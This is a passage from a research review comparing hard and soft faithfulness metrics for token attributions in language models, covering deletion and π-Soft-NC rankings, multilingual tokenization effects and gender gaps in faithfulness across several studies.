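| NC | 0.025 | 0.046 | 40% |
| Soft-NC | 0.017 | 0.111 | 92% |
| NS | 0.044 | 0.042 | 32% |
| Soft-NS | 0.017 | 0.102 | 89% |

The spread across methods fell by about a third for comprehensiveness and by more than half for sufficiency, while the spread across datasets more than doubled for both. How well a soft metric separates real attributions from random ones therefore depends mostly on the dataset and very little on the attribution method. On MultiRC, for example, the diagnosticity of Soft-NC was between 0.397 and 0.415 for all five methods.

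DeepLIFT on film reviews was the main exception. It had the highest diagnosticity of any method for Soft-NC (0.562, compared with at most 0.407 for the others) but the lowest for Soft-NS (0.347, compared with at least 0.489 for the others).

A small spread across methods is not necessarily a good sign. As with the AG News results, it could mean that the score depends mostly on something the methods share. A metric that ignored the attribution would have almost no spread.

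Zhao and Aletras noticed that AG News has a high Soft-NC value and a low Soft-NS value, while MultiRC has the opposite pattern. They suggest that these datasets' larger training sets (102,000 and 24,029 texts, against fewer than 7,000 for the other two) made the models more sensitive to task-specific tokens. But training set size can't easily explain opposite patterns. The datasets also differ in text length, task and model, and four datasets are too few to separate these influences.

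### Deletion and π-Soft-NC rank methods differently

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests on the three classification datasets, IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ. They removed tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the predicted class changed. The table gives the averages over these datasets. Higher is better in every column.

| Source of the scores | Deletion, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Llama | Deletion, Mistral | π-Soft-NC, Mistral |
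| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.760 | 0.283 | 0.394 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.768 | 0.302 | 0.423 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 1.050 | 0.271 | 0.455 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.979 | 0.261 | 0.457 |
| Input×gradient | 0.265 | 0.967 | 0.260 | 0.457 |
| Saliency | 0.246 | 0.970 | 0.259 | 0.454 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.956 | 0.252 | 0.450 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.870 | 0.233 | 0.445 |
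| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.871 | 0.238 | 0.430 |

Attention and value zeroing have the two best deletion results for both models and the two worst results on π-Soft-NC, where they do worse than random scores. Across the eight real methods, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.2 for each model.

For Llama, this conflict comes mostly from averaging. BoolQ dominates the π-Soft-NC average but counts about as much as the other datasets in the deletion average. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.365 on π-Soft-NC, and value zeroing and random scores both average 0.362. On BoolQ, attention and value zeroing also do worse than the gradient-based methods in the deletion test. The two tests agree fairly well within BoolQ (a correlation of 0.64) and IMDb (0.69), but hardly at all within SST2 (0.17).

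The disagreement for Mistral is harder to dismiss. On SST2, attention and value zeroing did best on deletion, at 0.355 and 0.349, and worst on π-Soft-NC, at 0.336 and 0.314. Random scores had the highest π-Soft-NC (0.466). Leaving out BoolQ widens the gap here, with averages of 0.400 for attention, 0.357 for value zeroing and 0.443 for random scores. Attention and value zeroing beat random scores on Mistral's average over all five datasets, but only because of the generation tasks.

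Tests that keep the important tokens agree with each other more than tests that remove them do. Huang and Chan's insertion test, which adds tokens back in order of importance, has a rank correlation with π-Soft-NS of about 0.90 for Llama and 0.43 for Mistral. Both tests rank random scores last for both models.

These comparisons can't show which test is right. Value zeroing resembles the deletion test, and Huang and Chan note that it should in theory have set the upper limit if the test had measured probabilities instead of class changes. Its good deletion results are therefore weak evidence that π-Soft-NC underrates value zeroing. But π-Soft-NC rates random scores above every real method for Mistral on SST2, which is hard to defend.

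Rankings on π-Soft-NC also changed with model size. On the average over five datasets, attention ranked below random scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but second for the 70-billion-parameter one (0.416, just behind Grad-ELLM's 0.420). DeepLIFT fell from second place to below random scores. The larger model may use its input differently. However, its BoolQ scores were not unusually high, so part of the change probably comes from BoolQ losing its influence on the average.

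### Hard and soft metrics reach different conclusions

The two kinds of metric led to different conclusions on the multilingual study's main question. The table shows how much higher each score was on XLM-R than on the monolingual RoBERTa, again after dividing by the random score.

| Language | NC | NS | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −0.378 | −0.143 | −0.005 | 0.013 |
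| Chinese | −0.156 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.051 |
| Spanish | −0.121 | −0.153 | −0.034 | −0.012 |
| French | −0.455 | −0.193 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| Hindi | −0.013 | −0.008 | −0.014 | 0.027 |

Attributions score as less faithful on XLM-R in every language under NC and NS, often by a wide margin, but the soft metrics show hardly any difference. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the fixed rationale lengths may have biased the hard metrics.

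They trace the gap in hard scores mainly to tokenization. XLM-R's tokenizer splits 26.1% of English words into pieces, while the monolingual RoBERTa's tokenizer splits 7.6%. To test this explanation, they gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa's tokenizer. Attention's NC on the French tasks rose from 1.087 to 1.394, much closer to its 1.573 on the French RoBERTa. Its Soft-NC barely changed, from 1.100 to 1.097.

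Soft-NC's insensitivity to word splitting is an advantage if splitting merely distorts the deletion test, for example because a short rationale then contains fragments of words. But splitting might also make attributions less faithful, in which case Soft-NC failed to detect a real change.

Soft-NC seems to react to very little. In the French experiment, which covered four models and five attribution methods, all 20 Soft-NC values were between 1.087 and 1.102, while the NC values ranged from 1.001 to 1.667. In Chinese and Hindi, the average Soft-NC for every model was between 0.995 and 1.012, about the same as for random scores. If Soft-NC doesn't separate real attributions from random ones, it is unlikely to detect a difference between models.

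The two kinds of metric also disagree in a study of gender. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, asked whether attributions are equally faithful for texts about men and women. They tested six attribution methods on five language models, with five runs of each combination, and counted the runs in which the scores for the two groups differed significantly. They used these datasets:

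- **GECO** has pairs of sentences that differ only in words like "he" and "she", and the model has to identify the gender.
- **Stereotypes** has similar pairs, and the model has to decide whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype.
- **COMPAS** has records of defendants turned into short texts, and the model has to predict whether they will reoffend.

| Dataset | Runs with a significant gender gap, hard metrics | Runs with a significant gender gap, soft metrics |
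| --- | --- | --- |
| GECO (two versions) | 87% | 98% |
| COMPAS | 63% | 40% |
| Stereotypes | 71% | 17% |

Soft metrics found gaps more often on GECO but much less often on the other two datasets. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that soft removal can help reduce disparities in faithfulness, as long as gender is not itself the label. But the attributions were the same for both kinds of metric. Soft erasure changed how often the test reported a gap, and there is no independent evidence of how large the gap really was. (Dhaini and colleagues say that comparing metrics was not their aim.)

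As in the other studies, the soft results depended little on the attribution method. For TinyBERT on COMPAS, all six methods had one significant run out of five on each soft metric, while the hard-metric counts ranged from one to five. For BERT on Stereotypes, no method had a significant run on either soft metric, while the hard-metric counts ranged from two to five.

For a given model, the gap also often had the same direction across all attribution methods, with both hard and soft metrics. On GECO, this could be because the classifier has a default answer. If it tends to answer "male" when it has little information, masking will change its prediction more for sentences about women than for sentences about men, however good the attributions are. Carton and colleagues found a similar problem with the default answer "no attack".

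### Deletion tests are still the usual choice

Soft metrics have not replaced hard ones. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes removing the highlighted tokens, or keeping only those, as the common way to test whether the highlighted tokens are faithful. It cites soft erasure as one of several refinements, alongside averaging over rationale lengths and normalising scores so they can be compared across models.

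Sun warns that such tests may shift the input distribution, remove useful context or capture only one kind of dependence between an explanation and a prediction. Sun therefore treats them as specific diagnostics, to be read alongside other properties of an explanation. In one experiment in the thesis, highlighted tokens had high faithfulness scores but were not necessarily good indicators of how a model used its context.
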